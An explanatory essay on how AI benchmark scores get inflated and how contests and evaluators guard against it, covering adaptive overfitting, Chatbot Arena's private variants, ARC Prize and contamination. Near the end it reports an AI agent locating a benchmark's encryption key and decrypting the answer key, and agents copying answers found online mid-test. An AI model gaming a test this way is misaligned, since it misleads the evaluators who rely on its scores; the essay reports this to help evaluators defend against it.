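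Recht and colleagues found that recent models lost less accuracy than older ones. Overfitting would explain a fall in scores, but it would have hurt recent models most, because their developers had the longest history of scores to learn from. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and about 1.7 on CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, even though most researchers had tuned their models on the ImageNet pictures that Recht's team replicated, with access to the correct labels.

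Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the fall in accuracy to the way the replication matched new pictures to old ones, which relied on how often workers agreed that a picture fitted its label. An estimate from a few workers depends partly on chance, so a picture chosen for its high agreement is usually less clear than it seemed. Correcting for this left 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points unexplained. Adaptive overfitting may account for part of the rest.

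Kaggle's contests avoid this difficulty because a random split makes the public and final sets equally hard, apart from chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, and focused on the 34 that used plain accuracy. The average gap between the two scores was mostly within 2 percentage points, and the final score was as likely to be higher as lower. Overfitting should be worst among the top tenth of entries in the four largest contests, one of which received 35,247 submissions, but the gap there was about a point at most.

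Five contests had larger gaps, and each had an obvious defect. One had not split its data randomly, another took its 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or final set of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. Their most sensitive statistical check found more large gaps than chance would produce, so some mild overfitting probably occurred.

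Blum and Hardt had already offered one explanation for results like these. A developer who uses the hidden test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily. Roelofs and colleagues cite theoretical work that suggests two more explanations. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand entries amount to far fewer independent attempts. When a question has many possible answers, such as ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a developer also learns less from each score about which answer is right.

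Kaggle's prize rules probably matter as much. Prize money depends on the final set, so participants gain nothing by inflating their public scores. A company selling a language model gets its publicity from the public leaderboard, and nobody rescores the model on a final set. Many language model tests also have far fewer than 10,000 questions. Cioppa and colleagues note that by 2024 the ARC Prize had reported roughly 10,000 scores on a private set of 100 puzzles. The studies from 2019 are good evidence about large tests where participants have no incentive to inflate public scores, but they aren't a reliable guide for an evaluator with a few hundred questions and commercial entrants.

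### Choosing the best of many private entries

A developer can also benefit from repeated scoring without learning anything from the scores. Testing many versions on one benchmark and publishing only the highest score makes a model look better than it is, as does publishing the best of five benchmark results. If ten variants each have a true accuracy of 50% and make unrelated mistakes on a 1,000-question benchmark, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, too high. The excess rises to 3.6 points with 50 variants and 4.0 with 100, whereas the majority-vote attack gains 10 points from 100 submissions.

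Variants of one model usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the excess. If any two of the ten variants get different marks on only 10% of the questions, the excess falls to about 1.1 points. Either way, the remedy is for the developer to choose among its variants using one set of questions, and for the evaluator to then score the chosen variant on another set and publish that result.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

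The best-documented case involving language models is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Users submit a request and vote between answers from two anonymous models. A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points to about 51%. Users constantly submit new requests, so Chatbot Arena isn't a fixed held-out test set, but selecting among private entries works the same way as it would on one.

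In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

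To test the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulation suggested a much bigger advantage, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. The main text reports about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary reports about 100 points from testing 10.

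LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes the best of many results. The response makes a stronger point about the size of the effect. Using real Arena data, it estimates that testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points to the best score. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high.

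Singh and colleagues got larger numbers because their simulated variants differed in quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's operators object that the simulation mixes luck with real improvement, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that doing well in the Arena always means being a better model, so this objection may not settle the matter. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly released version separately.

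The two sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When they fine-tuned a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this isn't evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. That goes too far, since Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings. But that correlation is across existing models, and a model trained for one ranking might not gain as much on the other. LMArena also says any provider may test variants privately, under a policy it has published since March 2024.

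Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. LMArena promised a narrower change in its *Leaderboard Policy*. If a provider tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends the provisional label to every model tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are "enough" to remove it. Providers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant.

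If the old votes still count, new votes only gradually reduce the part of a rating that came from luck. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 more. Calculating the published rating from new votes alone would remove the excess at once. Neither method corrects for a model tuned to please voters, because new voters like the same things.

### Making a leaderboard harder to rig

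Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of tasks, and the method of combining them affects how much a developer gains by concentrating on a few. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They did this for all 22 models on a leaderboard covering the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and all 4,507 models on one covering the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number for the median model.

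| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks won against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The average win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. It is the most robust because coming first on a task counts the same however large the lead. Under a plain average, raising a score on one task from 30% to 100% can make up for weakness on many others.

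These numbers describe training on the test material itself, which a hidden test makes difficult. They still matter for what an evaluator should report, because a developer can use separate task scores to see where effort would help most. Models near the top also need to train on far fewer tasks than the median suggests. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could reach first place under a plain average by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with one (5%) under average win rate, a difference of only two models. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks, so real manipulation would usually require training on more tasks.

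When models are ranked by average win rate, adding or removing one can change the order of the others. Stanford's HELM project chose a plain average for its 2025 leaderboard partly for that reason.

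## Running a community challenge

A community challenge is an open contest in which many teams work on the same task and an organiser scores them on data they have not seen. DARPA's speech tests in the 1980s worked this way with a handful of laboratories. Later contests were open to anyone, often with prize money, and their organisers had to write rules for thousands of competitors they didn't know.

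| Contest | Who paid | What teams submitted | Basis of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP (since 1994) | Mainly the US National Institutes of Health | Predicted protein structures | Structures not yet public |
| Netflix Prize (2006–2009) | Netflix | Predicted film ratings | About 1.4 million hidden ratings |
| ImageNet (2010–2017) | Universities and technology companies | Labels for pictures | At least 100,000 pictures with hidden labels |
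| AI Mathematical Olympiad, second contest (2024–2025) | XTX Markets, a trading firm | Code and a model | 50 newly written problems |
| K Prize, first round (2024–2025) | Andy Konwinski, a software entrepreneur | Code and a model | Software bugs reported after entries closed |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-2 contest (2026) | The ARC Prize Foundation and its donors | Code and a model | 120 private puzzles |

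### Defining the task and the score

An organiser must first decide exactly what teams will produce. Cioppa and colleagues describe a field that has lacked such a decision for years. Researchers who look for damaged buildings in satellite pictures have asked programs to sort pictures into damaged and undamaged, to give each building one of four damage levels, or to label every pixel. Nobody can compare results across these versions, and some of them leave out information rescuers need. For example, if a map square can only be "damaged building" or "no damaged building", an intact street and an empty field get the same label. And if only 20 of 1,000 squares contain damage, a program that always answers "no" is still right 98% of the time.

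The Netflix Prize showed that the choice of score matters just as much. Netflix asked teams to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. It squared the error of each prediction, averaged the squares and took the square root, so errors of 0, 1 and 2 stars on three films give √(5/3), or about 1.29. Netflix's own program, Cinematch, scored 0.9525 on the final test, and the company offered $1 million to the first team to cut that score by 10%, to 0.8572. Cinematch was the contest's baseline, an existing system that entrants can use to see what ordinary methods achieve. Publishing a baseline also lets the organiser find mistakes in the data and the scoring before hundreds of teams do.

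Teams took almost three years to reach the target, and Netflix then left most of the winning system unused. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the company had adopted two of the more than 100 algorithms in the entry that won an interim prize in 2007. The extra accuracy of the final winner did not seem to justify the engineering work. Netflix had also moved from posting DVDs to streaming, which made predicted star ratings less important. The contest measured prediction error well but did not penalize complexity, so teams kept adding algorithms for tiny gains. A limit on running time would probably have produced a slightly less accurate winner that Netflix could use.

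### Releasing data and fixing the rules

Teams need training data, and releasing it can cause harm the organiser didn't expect. For its first contest, Netflix published about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers, with the names removed. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings and their rough dates could often pick out that customer's whole record. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission.

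NIST's *OpenASR20 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020) is a useful model for a rulebook. The contest grew out of a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It covered speech recognition in ten languages with little training data, including Amharic, Guarani and Somali. It scored systems by word error rate, which is the number of missed, added and wrong words divided by the number of words spoken. A system that misses 5 words out of 100, adds 3 and gets 10 wrong has a rate of 18%.

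Every team had to enter a system trained on the same 10 hours of recordings in the language concerned and no other speech. It could also enter one trained on any publicly available speech. DARPA's contractors had once failed to agree on which of these conditions to use. Using both shows whose method is better on the same data and how much more data helps. The plan also set rules for many small matters that teams would otherwise dispute afterwards, such as how to score coughs, hesitations and half-finished words. It barred teams from using commercial speech recognition software, hiring native speakers or advertising their rank.

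### Answers, code or access

In the NIST contest, teams downloaded the test recordings and sent back transcripts. ImageNet and Netflix also had teams submit answers. This costs the organiser very little, since it needs only a scoring program, but it gives teams the test inputs. NIST forbade teams to examine the recordings before the test ended, but it could hardly check what they did in their own laboratories.

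ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad ask for code instead. A team uploads its program and model to Kaggle, which runs them against the hidden questions on a machine without internet access. The team never sees the questions, but somebody has to pay for the computing, and companies that won't hand over their best models don't enter.

An organiser can include companies that won't hand over their models by testing those models on the companies' own servers. The questions then leave the organiser's control, and the organiser has to take each company's word for which system answered them. Contests that accept both submitted models and remote access should therefore rank the two groups separately.

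### Limiting computing power

A contest that runs teams' code also has to limit the code's running time. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, a system that searches through possible answers can always score higher with more computing power, so a score is meaningful only alongside its computing budget. The 2024 contest gave each entry about $10 of computing, up to 12 hours on one graphics processor. A separate leaderboard let entrants use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on commercial models.

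The best scores were close, at 55.5% under the tight limit and 53.6% under the loose one, though they came from different sets of 100 puzzles, so the comparison is rough. A year later, extra spending clearly helped. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that software from the company Poetiq, which had a Google model repeatedly check and revise its answers, raised the model's score on the next set of puzzles from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

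The limit also largely determines the computing bill. The winning system of 2025 cost $0.20 per puzzle, or $48 for the 240 hidden puzzles. If all 15,154 entries that year had cost as much, the total would have been about $730,000, compared with $50,000 in prizes for top scores.

### Showing provisional scores

Provisional scores keep teams interested and show them when something is broken, but organisers have to limit submissions to prevent adaptive overfitting. The best-known breach of such a limit happened at ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five guesses. ImageNet was also where the neural network AlexNet cut the best error rate to about 15% in 2012, against 26% for the runner-up, and most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

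Between contests, researchers could use the organisers' server to score new systems against the hidden labels, at most twice a week. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.82%. The organisers then reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 within five days. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organisers barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

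It is hard to tell how much the extra submissions helped Baidu. On 100,000 pictures, an error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good systems with unrelated mistakes would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Versions of one system make similar mistakes, so luck alone probably gave Baidu less than that, and its lead over Google was 0.24 points. This calculation leaves out any gain from using the scores to decide what to change next. An organiser can make such a breach harder by tying accounts to named institutions before showing any scores.

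NIST revealed much less in 2020. During the test week, a team could make up to five submissions for each language and training condition. Teams saw only the overall score of each submission, and nobody saw the leaderboard until the week was over.

### Freezing entries and scoring once

Like Kaggle's contests, the Netflix Prize had a final set on which teams got no feedback. Netflix split its 2.8 million hidden ratings into two random halves and didn't tell teams which ratings were in which half. A team could submit once a day and saw its score on the first half only. When the contest closed in July 2009, a team called The Ensemble led the public leaderboard with a 10.10% improvement over Cinematch, Netflix's own system, just ahead of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos with 10.09%. On the second half, both teams had improved on Cinematch by 10.06%. Netflix gave the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos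 because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

Both teams lost only a few hundredths of a point between the halves, after nearly three years of feedback. A loss that small is about what one would hope for with 1.4 million ratings in each half, but organizers of a contest with 100 questions can't count on it.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests predictions of protein shapes against answers that are not yet public. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its chemical sequence and hold back the shape until predictions are in. The main score averages the percentages of the protein's building blocks that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. Biologists accepted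 the result quickly, in large part because DeepMind could not have trained on the answers. But CASP can test only as many proteins as laboratories are willing to supply.

The K Prize went further by collecting its questions after entries closed. Konwinski offered $1 million to the first team whose openly available model solved 90% of a set of real software bugs. Teams had to submit by March 12, 2025, and the organisers then built the test from bug reports filed on the code-sharing site GitHub after that date, so no submitted model could have trained on them. The winner of the first round, announced that July, solved 7.5% and received $50,000.

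At the time, the best systems were solving about 75% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, an older public test built from similar bug reports. Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because K Prize entries ran offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. The new bugs may also have been harder. To separate these causes, the organisers would have had to run the same entries on old and new bugs of matched difficulty. Collecting questions late also meant entrants waited four months for a result.

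### Checking winners and publishing methods

Before announcing a winner, an organiser should rerun the winning code, check for rule violations and make sure the method is published. NIST required every team to submit a description of at least five pages within two weeks of the test, covering all the data it had used. ARC Prize pays only teams that publish their code. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but turned down the prize to keep its method private. First prize went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%.

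Entrants do reuse published code. The 2025 winner built on the ARChitects' 2024 system. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 entry that combined the 2025 winner's system with their own puzzle solver, which uses no neural network. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, while the 2025 winner scored 24.03% in the 2025 final.

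### ARC Prize from 2020 to 2026

ARC Prize has faced almost all of these choices and changed its mind about several. The software engineer François Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles for both provisional and final scores, and together they reported about 10,000 scores on those puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* calls this a significant risk of overfitting.

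The organisers found another weakness in the private set by pooling old entries. The best entry in 2020 solved only 20% of the puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, and every entry relied on some form of brute-force search. Brute-force search, which Chollet didn't regard as intelligent, could therefore solve nearly half the test. Any organiser can run this check after a first contest, at almost no cost.

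On its secondary leaderboard, ARC Prize treated a score as overfitted if the results on the semi-private and public sets differed by more than 10 points. One entry scored 47.5% on the semi-private set and 62.8% on the public set. But a gap of more than 10 points can arise without overfitting. The semi-private set had 100 puzzles and the public set had 400, so a system that would get 50% on both in the long run would exceed the limit by chance about 7% of the time. The public puzzles were also easier.

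For 2025 the organisers introduced ARC-AGI-2, using its semi-private puzzles for provisional scores and its private puzzles for the final ones. The contest drew 1,455 teams. Two researchers from the chipmaker NVIDIA won with 24.03%, far below the 85% needed for the grand prize. They used what NVIDIA describes as a fine-tuned version of a small 4-billion-parameter model. The second team scored 16.53%.

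The new sets dealt with leakage through scores, but not with training on imitation puzzles, which *ARC Prize 2025* describes as a problem for both generations of the test.

A year later, scores were so high that the contest had little room left to measure progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. With 120 puzzles, that score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Better open models account for at least part of the jump. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing an open model of 176 billion parameters to fit on four graphics processors, where it wrote and tested programs for each puzzle. The system scored 87.22% on the provisional leaderboard within the 12-hour limit. The private set can't show whether such systems would do as well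 on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, because its puzzles resemble the public ones.

The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, first tried the format in a 30-day contest in 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists three private games and a winning score of 12.58%, by a member of the research company Tufa Labs. Tufa Labs also won the full contest in 2026, with 72.56%. Frieder's best provisional score in that contest was higher, at 75.56%, which shows why the winner has to be decided on a separate final set.

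### Verified scores and the dispute over the harness

Most readers of ARC scores care about commercial models, which can't enter an offline contest. Companies had been announcing their own scores, using puzzles and prompts they chose themselves. The ARC Prize foundation responded with ARC Prize Verified, a programme under which the foundation recognises a score only if it has run the model on its hidden puzzles itself. A panel of academics audits the procedure, and its first four members were Todd Gureckis, Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. At the same time, the foundation announced donations from five AI companies and promised donors no special treatment.

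Because verification has the foundation set the test conditions instead of the companies, the foundation must make them fair. In spring 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. That July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test software discarded the model's reasoning between moves. Keeping the reasoning and letting the model condense long conversations tripled the score of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

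The foundation now reports some models' scores under two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. The scores below are from that announcement and from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
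| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not reported |

These gaps are far bigger than leakage or lucky selection would usually produce. The harness can also change which company comes first. Anthropic's model leads under the standard harness, while an OpenAI model has a perfect score with the adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the adapter is closer to how customers would use the product, so neither is simply correct. Running the full test on GPT-6 Astra also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, because the model didn't have to work everything out again.

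OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% in its announcement, according to EconoTimes (October 2026). Readers could put that figure in context only because the foundation had run and published both versions.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize

XTX Markets set up a $10 million fund in 2023, half of it for the first openly shared AI model to perform at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The rest funds smaller contests on Kaggle. Teams submit code that runs offline on unpublished problems, and winners must release their work, much as in ARC Prize. Every answer in the first two contests was a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer could mark it and guesses were rarely right. This format can't test proofs, which the real Olympiad requires.

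A team from the non-profit group Numina won the first contest in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems, while the next team solved 22. NVIDIA researchers won the second contest, which had harder problems, with 34 of 50 in April 2025. That score has a standard error of about 3.3 problems, so a rival two problems behind could easily be the better system. The fund had problem-setters write new questions for each contest, whereas ARC Prize scored teams on the same 100 puzzles for years. New questions prevent leakage from building up over repeated use, but they make it harder to tell whether a higher score reflects a better system or easier questions.

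In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had reached the gold-medal standard. Neither company released its model, so neither could claim the prize money. A prize restricted to open models measures only the models that anyone can download and run, which may be well behind the leading companies' best models.

### What prize money buys

Prizes attract a lot of work for very little money. The $50,000 for top scores in ARC Prize 2025 comes to about $34 for each of the 1,455 teams. In 2026, by Faisal's figures, 8,466 teams made 98,208 entries across the two contests for nearly $1 million in prizes, or about $118 per team. Almost nobody can have entered for the expected winnings, and a $25,000 prize would matter little to NVIDIA, whose researchers also competed. Prize money seems to work mainly as publicity, and teams come for reputation, experience or a chance to show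 off a product.

It's hard to say how many of the extra teams in 2026 came because of larger prizes. The total prize money did rise, with $700,000 listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* and another $850,000 in its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. But there were also two contests instead of one, and AI systems that write code had made it much easier to enter. Submissions to the paper contest, which had doubled to 90 in 2025, rose to 708 in 2026.

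A prize persuades a team to publish its code only if the team values the money more than keeping its methods secret. After MindsAI's refusal, the organisers concluded that such prizes would not persuade large companies or start-ups with investors to share their methods. By then, at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding were working on the puzzles. In 2026 the ARC Prize foundation added two prizes during the ARC-AGI-3 contest for the best entries that were already open. It paid the first, worth $37,500, for work submitted by June 30. Awarding prizes partway through, rather than at the end, lets other teams use the winning ideas in the same contest.

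Setting a score threshold for a prize also means the sponsor pays only for success. Nobody claimed the $600,000 grand prize in 2024, and nobody has claimed the $700,000 that ARC-AGI-3 offers for a score of 100%. The final ARC-AGI-2 contest dropped the threshold and promised its grand prize to the top score, which would have met the threshold anyway.

Prize money doesn't pay for the work between contests, such as writing new questions, fixing faulty ones, keeping the servers running and answering complaints. CASP has run for three decades on donated protein structures and a small paid staff, without depending on prizes. Its grant from the National Institutes of Health ran out in 2025, and *Science* reported that the contest was nearing its end. Less than a year earlier, two of AlphaFold's developers had shared a Nobel Prize for the work that CASP had made famous. A sponsor who wants a contest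 to last should set aside money for staff before deciding the size of the prize.

Prizes probably also do little to attract entrants to unpopular tasks. If most entrants come for attention, $50,000 for speech recognition in Guarani will attract fewer teams than $50,000 for a test that people associate with human-level AI. NIST's 2020 contest covered Guarani and nine other languages because the US intelligence agencies wanted the technology and paid for the recordings, and its rulebook mentions no cash prize. There is little evidence on this, since nobody seems to have compared how many teams the same prize attracts for a popular and an unpopular task.

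### A sealed exam for language models

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose combining several of these safeguards in an occasional exam for general-purpose language models. Outsiders would send in difficult tasks, and a committee would choose among them in secret. Even the type of task would stay secret, so that a team could not train specially for, say, extracting facts from documents. Teams would get a syllabus with the answer format, the limits on time and length, and the rules for combining scores. The exam would then run as follows:

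1. The committee seals the tasks and publishes a fingerprint of the encrypted file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.
2. Teams hand over a model, or commit to a fixed version of one on their own servers.
3. The organisers run every entry through the same harness.
4. They publish the scores, followed by the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

The final step would let outsiders find wrong answer keys and unfair marking, which they can't do with a permanently private test. Committing to one entry before the exam also stops a team from testing 27 versions on it and publishing the best. A team could still choose among its versions using other benchmarks, but a lucky score on those would not raise its exam score.

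Cruz and Aji have proposed this exam but not yet run it, and they acknowledge most of its problems. New tasks can still overlap with training data, because people often write questions that resemble older ones. The fingerprint shows that nobody altered the tasks, but it can't rule out a leak. A company could also secretly route questions to a different model or to a tool, so Cruz and Aji would list results for models on company servers separately, as less trustworthy. They suggest asking some questions twice to catch a model that changes during the test, but an unchanged model with some randomness in its answers would sometimes fail that check too.

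Cruz and Aji's argument for a single harness, that differences in scores then reflect differences between models, looks weaker after the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. Its standard harness was the same for everyone, but it lowered one model's score by 30 points and another's by 48. Cruz and Aji accept that a harness can have bugs, and would rerun every entry after fixing one. But the ARC-AGI-3 harness dropped a model's reasoning between moves by design, and the companies affected would dispute that decision whatever the rules on bugs. Running each model under both a common harness and its developer's own would be fairer, but would cost about twice as much.

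The small number of tasks is also a serious problem. Suppose a model's score varies from one type of task to another with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its average over five types then has a standard error of 6.7 points, however many questions each type contains, and even with 20 types the standard error would be 3.4. Cruz and Aji would require tasks from distinct families of skills and report each result separately, which helps readers but doesn't make the overall ranking more reliable. Since the committee would publish everything afterwards, it would need new tasks for every exam, written by people who can't enter a model themselves and must keep their work secret for months. Cruz and Aji propose giving these task writers public credit and perhaps an award.

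## Keeping test questions secret

Test questions kept off the internet can still leak, for instance when an evaluator sends them to a company's servers during a test. An AI system can also learn the answers from other material without having seen the questions. Most safeguards block only one or two of these routes.

### Five kinds of leak

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks into five kinds by the safeguard each gets past. The first four reach a system through its training, while the fifth happens during the test.

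| Type | What reaches the system | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording or language | A company's web crawler copies a published test file | Holding the test back |
| Derivative | The material the question came from | A private genetics test uses case reports that anyone can read online | Questions that combine several sources, or unpublished sources |
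| Temporal | The outcome the question asks about | A model "predicts" a disease gene that researchers had found before its training ended | Questions about things still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | A model solves new word problems but fails when someone changes the names and numbers | Varying the pattern |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the answer key online | Cutting off the network and reading the agent's records |

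A private test set closes the first route and blocks the easiest form of the fifth, because an agent can't look up an answer key that nobody has put online. It does nothing about the other three. Angulo and colleagues conclude that it closes only the first, which is slightly too strong. Even careful secrecy gives the genetics test in the table little protection, since a model may already have been trained on every case report.

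People who publish scores rarely address all five types. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 38 documents, including companies' reports on new models and papers introducing benchmarks. None addressed all five, and only about 5% fully described a safeguard against direct leaks. The coders often disagreed about whether the fifth type could apply to a given test, so the figures for that type are rough.

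### Copies on the web

AI companies collect training text by copying web pages in bulk. If a researcher posts a test file for others to use, the file ends up in the collection even if nobody intends it, along with any forum threads that quote it. A leak can also change which model comes first, because it helps some models more than others. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment in which leaked material inflated the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters about 2.5 times as much as those of a model with 1 billion.

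Many test authors put a canary, a long random marker string that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. The search is easy to run and causes almost no false alarms, but it works only if developers choose to do it, and it misses every copy that has lost the string. Someone who discusses a single question in a blog post has little reason to include the string. If 100 web pages quote a question and two of them omit the string, a developer who filters carefully removes 98 pages and still trains on the question.

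Developers can also filter out text that shares long runs of words with a test, but this misses questions that have been reworded or translated. Angulo and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded test questions. The usual filters missed the reworded questions, and the model scored as well as GPT-4.

Encrypting the file hides its contents from web crawlers, which collect only scrambled text. Authors who want other researchers to use the test usually publish the key too, so encryption prevents accidental collection but won't stop anyone who looks for the answers. AI agents can now find and decrypt the answers themselves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the key to BrowseComp, a test of web research, in public code and used it to decrypt the answers.

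### Renewed questions

Replacing the questions regularly makes old leaks harmless. LiveBench adds new questions based on recent material, such as mathematics competitions and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after the model's training cutoff.

This works only if the evaluator knows when the training data ended. Companies state a date, but outsiders can rarely check it, and later rounds of training may add newer text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives results from March 2026 on 175 LiveCodeBench problems dated January to May 2025. The problems were 10 to 14 months old by then, and they were all new to the model only if its training data ended before January 2025. A narrow range of dates also makes the test small. If a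 model solves 70% of such problems, its score on 175 of them has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

New questions can also follow old patterns. Angulo and colleagues note that models with high scores on freshly written word problems often fail when someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Developers can cause this deliberately by training on huge numbers of imitation questions, as ARC Prize's organisers found with their puzzles. Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose a set of harmless changes before scoring and report results on both the original and the altered questions.

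Replacing old test questions with new ones does not protect against an agent that can search the web, because the answer to a newly published question may be online the same day.

### Agents that look up answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of leak when an agent searches the web during a test. In the mildest, the search results show the benchmark's name or a question number, which draws the agent away from research and towards pages about the test. In the second, a page gives some of the question's context, which narrows down the possible answers. In the worst, a page contains the question and its answer, which the agent only has to copy.

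After improving its detection software, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions of this sort in one of its own BrowseComp runs. It blocked the leaking pages and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The change was tiny because only three of the 1,266 answers turned out to depend on the leak. On a 50-question test, losing three answers would have lowered the score by six points.

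Answers can also be on the test machine. In many software tests, an agent has to fix a bug in a copy of a real project. If the copy includes the project's later history, the agent can find the official fix there. An evaluator can delete that history, disconnect the machine from the internet and read the record of what the agent opened.

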